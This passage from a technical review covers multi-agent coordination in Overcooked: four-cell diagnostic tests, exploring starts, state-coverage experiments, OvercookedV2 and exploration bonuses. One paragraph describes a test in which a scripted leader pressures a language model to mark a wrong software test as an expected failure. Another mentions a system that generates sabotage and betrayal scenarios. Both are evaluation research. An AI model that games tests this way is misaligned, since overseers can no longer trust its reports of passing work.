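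$$c(\mu, \nu) = \frac{J(\pi, \mu; \nu)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \mu; \nu)}$$

For example, if the agent scores 63 with an unfamiliar partner and the best response scores 140, the cell contains 45%. Cells where the best response scores zero have to be left out.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with new partners, uses the same kind of ratio, with an estimated best-response score as the denominator. Its developers made these estimates by training a PPO agent with each test partner and taking the highest score that any of these agents achieved with that partner. Some estimates were too low, because agents that had trained with many partners sometimes beat them, probably by learning skills from easier partners that are hard to learn from a difficult one. The developers therefore raised each estimate to the highest score any agent had achieved with that partner, a precaution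 that also makes sense here.

The following numbers are invented. They show five agents in one kitchen, with each score as a percentage of the best achievable one.

| Agent | Familiar partner, usual start | Familiar partner, unusual start | Unfamiliar partner, usual start | Unfamiliar partner, unusual start | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 90 | 38 | Varied starting states |
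| B | 95 | 90 | 45 | 42 | Varied partners |
| C | 95 | 40 | 45 | 35 | Varied starting states, then test again |
| D | 95 | 90 | 88 | 45 | Varied starts and partners together |
| E | 55 | 50 | 52 | 48 | Better basic training |

Agent A plays well with strangers but poorly when the kitchen is in an unusual state, so varying its starting states should help more directly than training it with new partners. Exploration bonuses or varied layouts might also work. Agent B copes with odd positions but not with strangers, which suggests that its habits clash with theirs. Agent D fails only when the position is odd and the partner is a stranger. It may, for instance, recover from an odd position only if its partner gives it room. Agent E plays poorly everywhere, so its low score with strangers is weak evidence of a coordination problem.

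Agent C is hard to diagnose because it may have two separate faults or only one. Bob in the Button Game failed in both ways although he lacked only experience with the other bulbs. One way to find out is to retrain agent C with the same partner but varied starting states. If its score with a stranger from the usual start rises from 45 to about 85, unusual states were causing most of the trouble. If that score stays near 45 while its score with the familiar partner from unusual starts rises to 90, agent C now fails only with strangers, as agent B does, and needs to train with new partners.

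The order matters because new partners also lead the agent into new states. If agent C improved after training with many partners, it would be unclear whether the partners or the states had helped. Varied starts don't fully separate the two effects either, because two copies of an agent starting from an unusual position may also discover new ways of working together.

Agent B handled the unusual starts in the test, but its result is still uncertain because those starts may not resemble the states that the unfamiliar partner creates. To check, one can record states from games with that partner and restart from them with the familiar partner. If the agent's score drops from 90 to 50, the first set of unusual starts was too narrow. If the score stays high, the clash of habits is the better explanation.

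If the familiar partner is a copy of the agent, the scores for agents A and C from unusual starts may exaggerate how badly one chef plays, because both chefs can freeze at once. Replacing the copy with a capable planner avoids this but also changes the partner. The unit tests are another check because they measure what the agent itself does. An agent that fetches the onion in time passes even if its copy does nothing useful afterwards.

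Recording more than the score can also help tell the two failures apart. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* counts how many moves the chefs block for each soup they deliver. Many blocked moves with a new partner suggest that their routes clash. An agent that stands alone in a corner is more likely to be in a state it can't handle.

Testers should also break scores down by time, because an agent that learns about its partner will do better later. *CooT* (2025) paired an agent with one partner for several episodes of Coordination Ring, then replaced that partner without warning. The new partner might prefer to stand still, keep moving or avoid picking up dishes. The agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to reach its normal score with the new partner. By contrast, Jing and colleagues' agents barely improved over 100 episodes with the same partner.

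Jing and colleagues' benchmark also shows the problem with leaving out a cell. It tests new partners in both familiar and new kitchens, but doesn't test familiar partners in new kitchens. Averaged over all partners, one of their agents fell from 8.1 points in the familiar kitchens to 2.6 in the new ones, where moving at random earned 8.0. The agent clearly plays badly with new partners in new kitchens, but without the missing cell, we can't tell whether it would also play badly there with a familiar partner.

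### What hand-written tests miss

Knott and colleagues point out that a perfect score on the unit tests would not show that an agent is robust, because the tests cover only failures that someone thought of or happened to see. They expected the list of tests to keep growing.

Knott and colleagues left a more systematic gap by discarding situations without one clearly right response. For example, if the partner in the onion-fetching test were holding nothing instead of a dish, fetching either a dish or an onion could be right, depending on what the partner prefers to do. Such situations were fairly rare in their list, but they are the ones where conventions matter, so an agent could pass every partner test and still clash with a new partner over who does what.

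The researchers suggest accepting any of several reasonable responses in these cases. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) takes a similar approach with language models. It divides the possible strategies in each scenario into cooperative and uncooperative ones, and places the agent among preset characters, some stubborn and some who cooperate only if others do. The agent's score depends on how many players end up cooperating. In Overcooked, however, two responses can each be reasonable and still fail together, as when both chefs fetch a dish. A test for conventions therefore has to let the game continue to show whether the pair resolves the conflict.

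Larger sets of test partners can provide some of this coverage. JaxAHT supplies hand-written, trained and human-derived partners for Overcooked, and also includes Hanabi and a foraging game. Its developers checked that the partners really differ, first by testing whether each needs its own best response. They recognised that this check could be misleading, because two similar partners may seem to need different responses if each response fails after a small change in the partner's play. The apparent difference in conventions would then be fragility in unfamiliar states. They therefore also trained a network to identify each pair from its play, and in Coordination Ring the pairs' behaviour fell into largely separate groups.

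Tests for language models now use scripted partners as well. In one test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a model must write a function without changing the software tests that check it, one of which is wrong. A scripted team leader pushes the model to mark the wrong test as an expected failure, then offers a loophole. The model fails if it agrees. In a second version, the leader gives the same facts without pushing, which separates the effect of the pressure from the difficulty of the task. By Knott and colleagues' criterion, the whole test is closer to a test of state robustness, because refusing is right whether or not the leader insists.

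Automation may help to find situations that people overlook. *Fig* (2026) describes a system that builds scenarios to elicit particular behaviours between language models, such as cooperation, betrayal or sabotage. From 436 combinations of a behaviour and an existing game, it produced 240 acceptable scenarios, of which 183 ran properly and 177 had a reliable way to detect the behaviour. An automatic version of the Overcooked tests would still need a person or a good planner to supply the right answers, because deciding what a chef should have done is harder than detecting sabotage.

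## Choosing the states from which training episodes start

In the four-cell test, agents A and C scored badly from unusual starting states even with a familiar partner. The most direct remedy is to start some training episodes in such states, for example with plates on the counters, a soup half cooked or the chefs face to face in a corridor, instead of in a clean kitchen. This changes only the starting-state distribution, not the rules, the rewards or the choice of partner.

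### Practice in states the policy would not reach

In the cooperative plate game, the training pressure on Bob to respond well to a plate was $8\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that Alice leaves one. The pressure vanished as she learned not to. Suppose that a share $\beta$ of training episodes now begins with the plate already on the counter. If $q$ is again the probability that Bob carries on cooking, then

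$$J = (1-\beta)\,[10(1-\varepsilon) + 8\varepsilon q] + 8\beta q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 8\,[(1-\beta)\varepsilon + \beta]$$

The derivative never falls below $8\beta$, so Bob keeps learning even if Alice never leaves a plate. Alice still loses points by leaving one, so she learns to keep to the routine. The pair eventually scores 10 in an ordinary game, and Bob also keeps cooking if a newcomer leaves a plate.

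Even a small $\beta$ makes a large difference. In the earlier example, a certain arrangement of objects came up 0.25 times on average in a training run of 250,000 episodes. If 1% of episodes start from that arrangement, it comes up about 2,500 times. If that 1% were split evenly among a thousand such arrangements, each would come up only about 2.5 times, but the network could apply what it learned in one to others like it.

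Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, described the same problem for a single agent. In a task with two states, a policy gradient method learned to stay in one of them. The share of time the agent spent in the other state fell from 20% to about one in ten million, and the agent's score stopped improving for a very long time. Their other example is a chain of 50 states with a goal at the right end, where two of the three actions move the agent left. An agent that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ timesteps to get from the left end to the goal. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. If some episodes start near the goal, the agent soon reaches it and can start learning.

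### Exploring starts

The standard name for this idea in reinforcement learning is exploring starts. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook uses it in an algorithm called Monte Carlo Exploring Starts. As *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) explains, each episode begins with a randomly chosen state and first action, and the agent then follows its current policy until the episode ends. The algorithm estimates the average return for each state-action pair, and the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate.

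The exploring-starts condition requires every state-action pair to have some chance of starting an episode. The random first action matters because the policy itself never tries other actions. For the chef who keeps picking up an onion and putting it back on the counter, starting episodes with the onion in hand would not help if the chef always put it down. A random first action will sometimes send the chef towards the pot instead. PPO explores somewhat because its policy is random, but very little once one action has a probability of 0.999.

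For decades nobody knew whether this algorithm always finds the best policy. Sutton and Barto called this "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning." *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states. In each state the agent can move, which earns 1 point, or stay, which earns nothing, so the best policy is always to move. But in 99.6% of simulated runs from one set of initial estimates, the algorithm ended up valuing the two actions equally in every state.

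Those runs used a version that updates only the pair that started the episode, and each estimate was an average of all the returns seen so far. An average over more returns changes more slowly. Moving had started more episodes than staying, so the estimate for moving was slower to rise when the policy improved. The estimate for staying could then overtake it, which made the policy worse again. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that this version finds the best policy if each update is scaled up in proportion to how rarely its action is chosen in that state. Their simulated runs of the version that updates every pair in an episode also got stuck.

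The counterexample doesn't apply directly to PPO, which works differently, but it shows that giving every state a chance to be the starting state doesn't guarantee success. The result also depends on how often each action is updated and by how much. Earlier proofs of success assumed that episodes start equally often from every state-action pair, which is infeasible in a large game such as chess, with its roughly $10^{45}$ positions.

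### Matching the starts to the states that matter

A designer who can't cover every state evenly has to prioritize some. The designer can choose them using a bound that Kakade and Langford derived for a single agent, here a chef whose partner follows a fixed policy.

Let $\nu$ be the distribution from which training episodes start, and $\pi$ the policy that training produces. Let $g$ measure how much improvement is left: it is the largest average advantage that any choice of actions could still gain in the states $\pi$ visits from those starts. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy, and $d^*(s)$ the share of time it spends in state $s$ when episodes begin from the standard start $\rho_0$, with later visits discounted. Then

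$$J(\pi^*; \rho_0) - J(\pi; \rho_0) \;\le\; \frac{g}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\nu(s)}$$

The left side is the number of points the trained agent loses in ordinary games compared with an optimal one. The proof first shows that this loss equals the advantages $\pi$ misses, weighted by how often the *optimal* policy visits each state:

$$J(\pi^*; \rho_0) - J(\pi; \rho_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^*(s) \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s, a)$$

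However, training makes the missed advantages small only on average over the states that $\pi$ visits. If the optimal policy spends much of its time in states that $\pi$ rarely visits, the loss can be large even when this average is small. Starting episodes from $\nu$ limits the loss because the first state of an episode accounts for $1-\gamma$ of the discounted time. So $\pi$ spends at least $(1-\gamma)\,\nu(s)$ of its discounted time in state $s$, even if its actions rarely lead there.

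Suppose an optimal policy spends 1% of its time in a certain state. If 1% of training episodes start there, the ratio for that state is 1. If episodes start evenly from a million states, the ratio is 10,000, and the guarantee is 10,000 times weaker. If no episode starts there, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is also 10,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict a score. It is more useful as a reason to start episodes in states that a good policy visits.

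However, a designer who doesn't yet have a good policy may not know which states those are. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a short history of such results, therefore lists this one as needing an oracle for the optimal state distribution. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of the task.

In a cooperative game, the states a good policy visits also depend on the partner. If a chef leaves plates everywhere, an agent playing the best response to that chef will often be in states with plates lying around. An agent that will meet unfamiliar partners should therefore start some training episodes in the states those partners bring about. But the bound assumes that the partner is the same in training and testing. Well-chosen starting states can teach an agent to act well in a kitchen full of plates without preparing it for what the partner who left them will do next.

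The same analysis helps explain why varied starts can lower ordinary scores, as Knott and colleagues found with starts from human games. An optimal policy is optimal from every starting state, but a network of limited size may not be able to represent such a policy. The best policy it can represent for varied starts may then score lower from the standard start. Kakade and Langford suggest, as a compromise, starting some episodes from $\nu$ and the rest from $\rho_0$.

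Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that Kakade and Langford's algorithm can fail even with good starting states and a set of available policies that includes an optimal one. The algorithm improves its policy in steps, and the intermediate policies it needs may be missing from the set. This worst-case result doesn't show how often the problem occurs with neural networks.

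### Where the starting states can come from

All of these methods need a simulator that can be reset to a chosen state. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, point out that an agent learning in the real world has no such option, and that researchers rarely combine PPO with resets even in simulation. They report that some people called it cheating when Go-Explore, an algorithm for Atari games, used resets. They consider this objection misplaced if the aim is to find the best policy for a simulator. Overcooked agents train in a simulator before they meet people, so their training can use resets.

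**Random reachable states.** The simplest method is to place the chefs and objects at random. The designer has to exclude states that could never occur, such as both chefs on the same side of the dividing counter in Forced Coordination, where practice would teach nothing useful. A more serious problem is that most reachable states are irrelevant. In the kitchen with ten free counters, each counter is empty or holds an onion, a dish or a soup. If all four options are equally likely, 7.5 counters are occupied on average. Only 436 of the 1,048,576 arrangements have two objects or fewer, so the agent would start in a nearly tidy kitchen about once in 2,400 episodes. Placing objects less densely fixes this problem, but it relies on the designer's knowledge of which states matter. Another option is to let two chefs move at random from the standard start and record the states they reach. Every recorded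 state is then reachable, but few of them involve soup.

**Recorded human play** provides starting states that people actually reach. The recordings must come from the same kitchen the agent trains in, and they are expensive to collect. Knott and colleagues also worried that games between two people may not include the situations that arise between a person and an agent.

**Perturbed states.** A designer can also make a few changes to the standard starting state. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, did this in six Overcooked kitchens. They made up to three changes at once, each putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter or some onions in an empty pot. Everything they added could have got there in normal play. They chose the changes either at random or with an attack that estimated which ones would most disturb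 the agent's usual actions.

Wang and Liu compared ordinary self-play agents given extra training with agents trained from a mixture of standard and perturbed starts. The table shows scores averaged over the six kitchens, in games of 800 timesteps. The same network controlled both chefs.

| Training | Standard start | Random changes | Changes chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
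| Self-play from varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Self-play, then imitation and varied starts | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The ordinary agents lost almost 90% of their score when up to three objects were misplaced. Training from varied starting states recovered much of that loss. The ordinary score fell in four kitchens and rose in two, though most of these differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The largest fall was in Coordination Ring, from 342 to 312.

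The third row is Wang and Liu's own method, which addresses a weakness of training from difficult starts. An agent that freezes when it sees a plate earns no points, so reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from. Wang and Liu first trained the network by imitation to act in a perturbed kitchen roughly as it would have in a tidy one, before training it with reinforcement learning. This raised the ordinary score as well.

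No agent played with an unfamiliar partner, so the experiment isolates the improvement in state robustness but doesn't show how much varied starts help with such partners. Its perturbations also cover only the three kinds of change that Wang and Liu listed, and only at the beginning of a game.

**States from cross-play.** The last source is games between agents from separate training runs. These games contain states that arise when agents with different habits play together, such as chefs stuck face to face, and the designer doesn't have to think of them in advance. However, this method requires training several agents, and it misses states that none of them bring about, such as a kitchen with plates left on several counters.

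| Source | Needs, besides a resettable simulator | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Random reachable states | A rule for which states can occur | Most starts are irrelevant |
| Recorded human play | Recordings from the same kitchen | Too few games, or the wrong situations |
| Perturbed states | A list of plausible changes | Gaps in the list, and starts too hard to learn from |
| States from cross-play | Several agents in training | Shared blind spots, and information about the test partners |

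### Ten agents and a shared buffer

Gessler and colleagues used states from cross-play to find out why self-play agents fail with each other in Overcooked. If the agents' only problem is unfamiliar states, practice in those states should close the cross-play gap even if no agent ever trains with another. They trained ten PPO agents per kitchen as follows:

1. Pair the agents with one another and play some episodes.
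2. Store every tenth state of these episodes in a buffer.
3. Train each agent in self-play, starting every episode from a random state in the buffer.
4. Empty the buffer and go back to the first step, for ten rounds in all.

Before the first round, the agents are untrained, so the first buffer holds states from almost random play. Later buffers reflect how the agents play as they learn. A 400-timestep episode supplies 40 states, at most one of which is the standard start, so agents trained this way rarely begin an episode there. In step 3, the same network controls both chefs throughout.

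Ten other agents were trained by ordinary self-play for the same number of timesteps. Every pairing then played 500 episodes from the standard starting state. In the table, "copies" is the self-play score and "others" is the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: copies | Ordinary: others | Gap | Varied starts: copies | Varied starts: others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
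| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap to close. Gessler and colleagues think this is because these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so agents from different runs play alike. In the other three kitchens, cross-play scores rose by 55 to 102 points. Some pairs of ordinary agents failed completely, while every pair of agents trained from varied starts managed to cook together.

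### How much of the gap coverage explains

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely due to poor state coverage, and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their strongest evidence comes from the Forced Coordination layout, where the gap shrank by 87% while the self-play score hardly changed. One chef has to pass ingredients to the other over a counter, and agents from different runs may well have learned to use different spots on it. An agent that has practised picking up onions from any spot can work with a partner that prefers a different one.

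The results in the other two kitchens are less clear. The gap closed by 58% in Counter Circuit but by only 40% in Coordination Ring, where it was largest.

Part of the difficulty is that self-play scores also rose, by 55 points in Coordination Ring and 21 in Counter Circuit, which widens the gap unless cross-play scores rise as much. The agents trained from varied starts scored only 16 points below the *original* self-play scores when in cross-play in Coordination Ring and 23 below in Counter Circuit, compared with 118 and 104 for ordinary agents. By that measure, coverage explains about 80% or more of the shortfall in all three kitchens.

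Neither measure is quite right. In Coordination Ring, about half the agents trained from varied starts scored about the same as before when paired with their copies, while the others found a faster way to work and scored around 300. Suppose that five agents score 215, five score 320, and a mixed pair works at the slower agent's pace. The average self-play score is then about 268 and the average cross-play score about 238, a gap of about 30 points even though every pair coordinates. The actual gap was 71, so if this rough model is right, about 40 points need another explanation. Clashing conventions are the obvious candidate, because the chefs can work well in either direction around the ring, but only if both choose the same one.

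The higher self-play scores also suggest that varied starts made the agents better at cooking in general. Some of the improvement with strangers may come from this general skill and have little to do with the states that strangers bring about.

The buffer may also let shared conventions form, although Gessler and colleagues write that they can't because no two policies train together. The starting states reflect how the other agents play. If most agents walk clockwise, the buffer will be full of states in which chefs are halfway round the ring, facing clockwise and holding onions they were carrying in that direction. An agent that starts from these states with its copy may learn to carry on clockwise because that is easiest. All ten agents draw on the same buffer, so they could develop the same habits without training together. The agents in the final test are also the ones whose games filled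 the buffer, so none of them is completely unfamiliar.

Two comparisons would help to settle this. The first is to train two groups of ten agents with separate buffers and then pair agents across the groups. This is also closer to the original idea of zero-shot coordination, in which firms agree on a method but can't exchange policies. The second is to fill the buffer with states that don't come from cross-play, such as randomly perturbed ones. If the gap shrank just as much, coverage would be the explanation. Gessler and colleagues report neither comparison. Their experiment shows that the right starting states can remove much of the gap, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of better coverage from that of a slight pressure towards common habits.

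### Kitchens with hidden information

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 partly to show that coverage isn't the whole problem, because the same method doesn't work in every kitchen. Each chef sees only two tiles in every direction. There are several recipes, and the correct one changes during the game. A correct delivery earns 20 points, and a wrong one loses 20. An indicator displays the current recipe, but only one chef is placed to see it, so that chef has to communicate it to its partner.

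The new kitchens come in three types, each with a simple and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed chef can use an arbitrary signal or pay to press a button that reveals the recipe, as in a longer version of the Cat-Dog game.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both chefs learn whether a delivery was correct. Two strangers can try out a signal and work out from the result what it means.
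- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed chef can show what to cook by putting the right ingredient in a pot.

Gessler and colleagues gave their agents a recurrent network for memory and trained ten agents with each of four methods: ordinary self-play, varied starts, other-play and fictitious co-play. Other-play randomly swaps the ingredients' identities for each agent during training, which prevents a code such as "onion on the counter means recipe one". Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a set of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Each cell of the table gives the average score with copies, then with others.

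| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
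| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

In Grounded Coordination Simple, agents trained from varied starts averaged 156 with copies of themselves and −17 with each other, a gap of 173. In the ring version, varied starts made no real difference. Gessler and colleagues watched the games and saw self-play agents signal by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

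Varied starts can't solve Grounded Coordination for the same reason that self-play fails in the Cat-Dog game. Whatever state an episode starts from, the informed chef trains with a copy of itself that shares its code, so it gains nothing by pressing the button. Training from more states makes both chefs better at using their code but doesn't teach either of them that a stranger may not know it.

Demo Cook is different because an ingredient in the pot is part of the dish, so it gives information about the recipe without an agreed code. Similarly, the bulb in the Button Game identifies the pet whichever button Alice presses. Better coverage should therefore help. Varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 in the simple version, but only from 40 to 60 in the wide version, so this explanation is incomplete.

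In Test-Time Wide, varied starts reduced the gap from 224 to 149, but 57 of those 75 points came from agents doing worse with their own copies, so the gap alone can mislead. One possible reason for the worse scores is that resets suit agents with memory less well. In these experiments, an agent's memory is blank at the start of each episode, so an agent that starts mid-game doesn't remember the earlier signals and deliveries, which it needs in this kitchen to interpret its partner. Gessler and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the scores varied widely between agents.

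The results in these kitchens are also relevant to the doubt about the shared buffer, which again contained signals from all ten agents. The agents did not converge on a common code, so starting states seem unlikely to pass on conventions of this kind. They could still pass on a direction of travel, because a single state shows that direction but not what an onion on a counter means.

Strangers can cooperate well in the OvercookedV2 kitchens, so the gaps there come from the training methods. Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs that beat all four methods in cross-play in every one of these kitchens. The programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged between 137 and 211 points when paired with programs from separate runs. In the Test-Time kitchens, where a fixed code is useless with a stranger, they averaged 155 and 177. Some of the programs announce the signal they will use, check whether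 the partner follows it, and switch to a new one if not.

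## Adding rewards for exploration

A designer who can't reset the simulator at will, or who doesn't know which states to start from, can instead reward the agent for finding unusual states itself. An intrinsic reward is a bonus that the training procedure adds to the game's own reward:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t}) + \beta\, b(s_t)$$

Here $b(s)$ measures how novel state $s$ is, and $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts relative to points from the game. Researchers add the bonus only during training, so the scores they report don't include it.

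### How the bonuses work

The simplest bonus uses a count. If the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $N(s)$ times, including the current visit, it receives $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$. With $\beta = 1$, this gives:

| Visits to the state | Bonus for the latest visit | Total bonus from all visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 198.5 |

An agent that visits one state 10,000 times collects about 199 points. If it spreads those visits evenly over 100 states, it collects about 1,859, so the bonus favours broad coverage.

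*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) used a variant that counts state-action pairs and gave the bonus only the first time a pair occurred in an episode. This stops an agent from collecting bonuses by going back and forth between two rarely visited states.

Exact visit counts are of little use in a large game because an exploring agent would keep reaching states with a count of one. Exact counting also registers a kitchen as an entirely new state if one plate has moved by one tile.

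Random network distillation, from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), replaces the count with a prediction error. A network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network $\hat{f}$ trains to output the same numbers in the states that the agent visits. The bonus is the second network's squared error:

$$b(s) = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

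The second network's prediction error is useful because it tends to be small in states similar to those the network has trained on and large elsewhere, even though the numbers being predicted are meaningless. In principle, the second network could learn to copy the first perfectly, even for states it has never seen, and the bonus would then be zero everywhere. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) instead draws the target numbers from a normal distribution. This is meant to make the bonus more consistent, and it allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus shrinks.

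State-entropy maximisation rewards an even spread of visits directly. If $d(s)$ is the share of time that the current policy spends in state $s$, the entropy of its visits is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s) \log d(s)$$

If an agent divides its time evenly among four states, the entropy is 1.39, but if it spends 97% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.17. To raise the entropy, the training procedure can give a bonus of $-\log d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the fraction of time spent in state $s$. In the uneven case, the bonus is 0.03 in the common state and 4.6 in each rare one. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, maximising the entropy of an agent's behaviours instead of its states. Its method repeatedly picks the behaviours that are rarest in the stored experience and explores with those.

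Entropy regularisation applies the same formula to the agent's actions:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

For an Overcooked agent with six actions, the policy's entropy is 1.79 if all the actions are equally likely, but only about 0.01 if one of them has a probability of 0.999. Most implementations of PPO already include an entropy term, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. This term makes the agent less predictable in the states it visits but doesn't direct it towards new ones. A chef with slightly random actions will often bump into a counter or pick up the wrong object, but will rarely carry six plates to six different counters.

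### Two reasons to explore

Researchers developed most of these bonuses to help agents find rewards. In Kakade and Langford's chain of 50 states, for example, where random play almost never reaches the goal, a novelty bonus would encourage the agent to go further along the chain. Once the agent has found the goal and learned the route, the designer can remove the bonus.

An agent that will meet unfamiliar states needs to keep exploring after it has a good strategy, so that its final policy also works in states that this strategy would avoid. Without the exploration bonus, its training narrows to its preferred route again.

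*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrated the difference in a grid of 25 squares. The agent always started training in one corner, four moves from the goal, and was tested from the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away. The agent stored a separate value for every square and action instead of using a neural network, so it couldn't apply what it had learned in one square to another.

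The researchers compared two ways of exploring. One agent usually took the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The other took the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the total number of timesteps so far and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the test start, the first agent did much worse and its results varied widely over 100 runs, while the second reliably found the best route. The researchers chose each method's settings by its test scores, so both had the same advantage.

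Neither agent needed to learn about the squares around the test start to score well in training. The second agent learned about them because its bonus kept sending it to actions it had tried less often. The logarithm makes the bonus for a neglected action grow slowly. If an agent has tried an action ten times and doesn't try it again, the bonus rises from $0.83c$ at timestep 1,000 to $1.07c$ at timestep 100,000.

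### Why states visited early can be forgotten

Every update to a neural network changes weights that it also uses in other states, whereas a table keeps its entry for a state until the agent returns there. Jiang and colleagues point out that a network may lose what it learned about states the agent no longer visits often, and that this can happen even with an exploration bonus once the agent has a good policy.

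A count bonus makes this more likely because it depends on past visits rather than current skill. Suppose an agent visits a kitchen full of plates 10,000 times in the first tenth of training and learns to cook there. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus for going back is then 0.01, and it never rises above that for the rest of training, even if the network forgets how to cook there.

The bonus in random network distillation fades too. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback of the method, along with its sensitivity to how the random network is initialised. If the predicting network forgot the plates when the agent's network did, its error would rise and the agent would return to them, but nothing makes the two networks forget the same states at the same time. A state-entropy bonus based on the current policy responds faster, since $-\log d(s)$ rises as soon as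 the agent stops visiting $s$. But the bonus responds slowly if the training procedure estimates $d$ from all past experience.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with fading by giving different amounts of exploration to copies of the agent that gather experience in parallel. All the copies use the same network, but some keep a large bonus throughout training while others mostly follow the best strategy found so far. The network therefore keeps receiving data from unusual states until training ends. Weltevrede and colleagues later tested this technique with 50 copies, using coefficients from about 0.45 down to 0.03.

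### Exploration and unfamiliar levels

Jiang and colleagues tested their approach with neural networks on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate a new level from each random seed. The agent trains on some levels and is then tested on the full range. Their method, EDE, gives a bonus to actions whose estimated value is uncertain. It trains several output layers on top of one network, each predicting the range of scores that might follow an action, and the bonus is larger where these predictions differ more.

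EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the same kind of agent without the new exploration method. Its mean score was about the same as that of the best competing method. Removing either the uncertainty bonus or the varied coefficients hurt performance, and removing the bonus hurt it more.

These results support the idea that exploration helps in new levels, but they don't isolate the effect of continuing to explore. Better exploration can also help an agent find good strategies in its training levels, which would raise its test score. EDE's results in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, don't isolate the effect either. EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the agent it was based on, but Crafter has no separate set of test worlds.

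Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, separate exploring from playing. Each training episode has two phases:

1. Choose a random number $k$ between 0 and a maximum $K$, and let an exploring policy that ignores the game's score act for $k$ timesteps.
2. Let the main agent take over from the state reached, and train it only on what happens from then on.

The first phase creates varied starting states without resetting the simulator to them. The method works with PPO because all of the main agent's training data comes from its own policy.

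Their smallest example shows why this can help even with states the agent could never reach in training. The agent must reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. It starts at the end of a different arm in each of four training tasks, and each task has its own background colour. On the shortest routes, the colour alone determines which way to move, so the network can ignore the agent's position. This is the kind of shortcut Suau and colleagues found in their mazes. Ordinary PPO learned all four tasks but often failed when the background was white. With up to eight random moves at the start of each episode, the agent saw every colour from every arm, and it did significantly better on white.

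In Procgen, the researchers trained a separate exploring agent with random network distillation and let it act for up to 200 timesteps. Explore-Go showed no clear difference from ordinary PPO in 11 of the 16 games. It looked somewhat better in three and somewhat worse in two, with only five runs per game. The three games where it looked better all have objects that move independently of the player, so the state changes a lot even if the player hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent wasn't good at exploring. If so, the first phase used up many timesteps and produced few useful starting states.

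Weltevrede and colleagues found clearer benefits in their follow-up paper. In Four Rooms, an agent has to walk through doorways to reach a goal. The agents trained on 200 layouts and were tested on 200 others with different doorways and goals. Over 20 runs, Explore-Go improved the test scores of both PPO and a DQN but worsened PPO's training scores. Timesteps spent exploring counted in the comparison, so the Explore-Go agents learned from less data than the ordinary ones.

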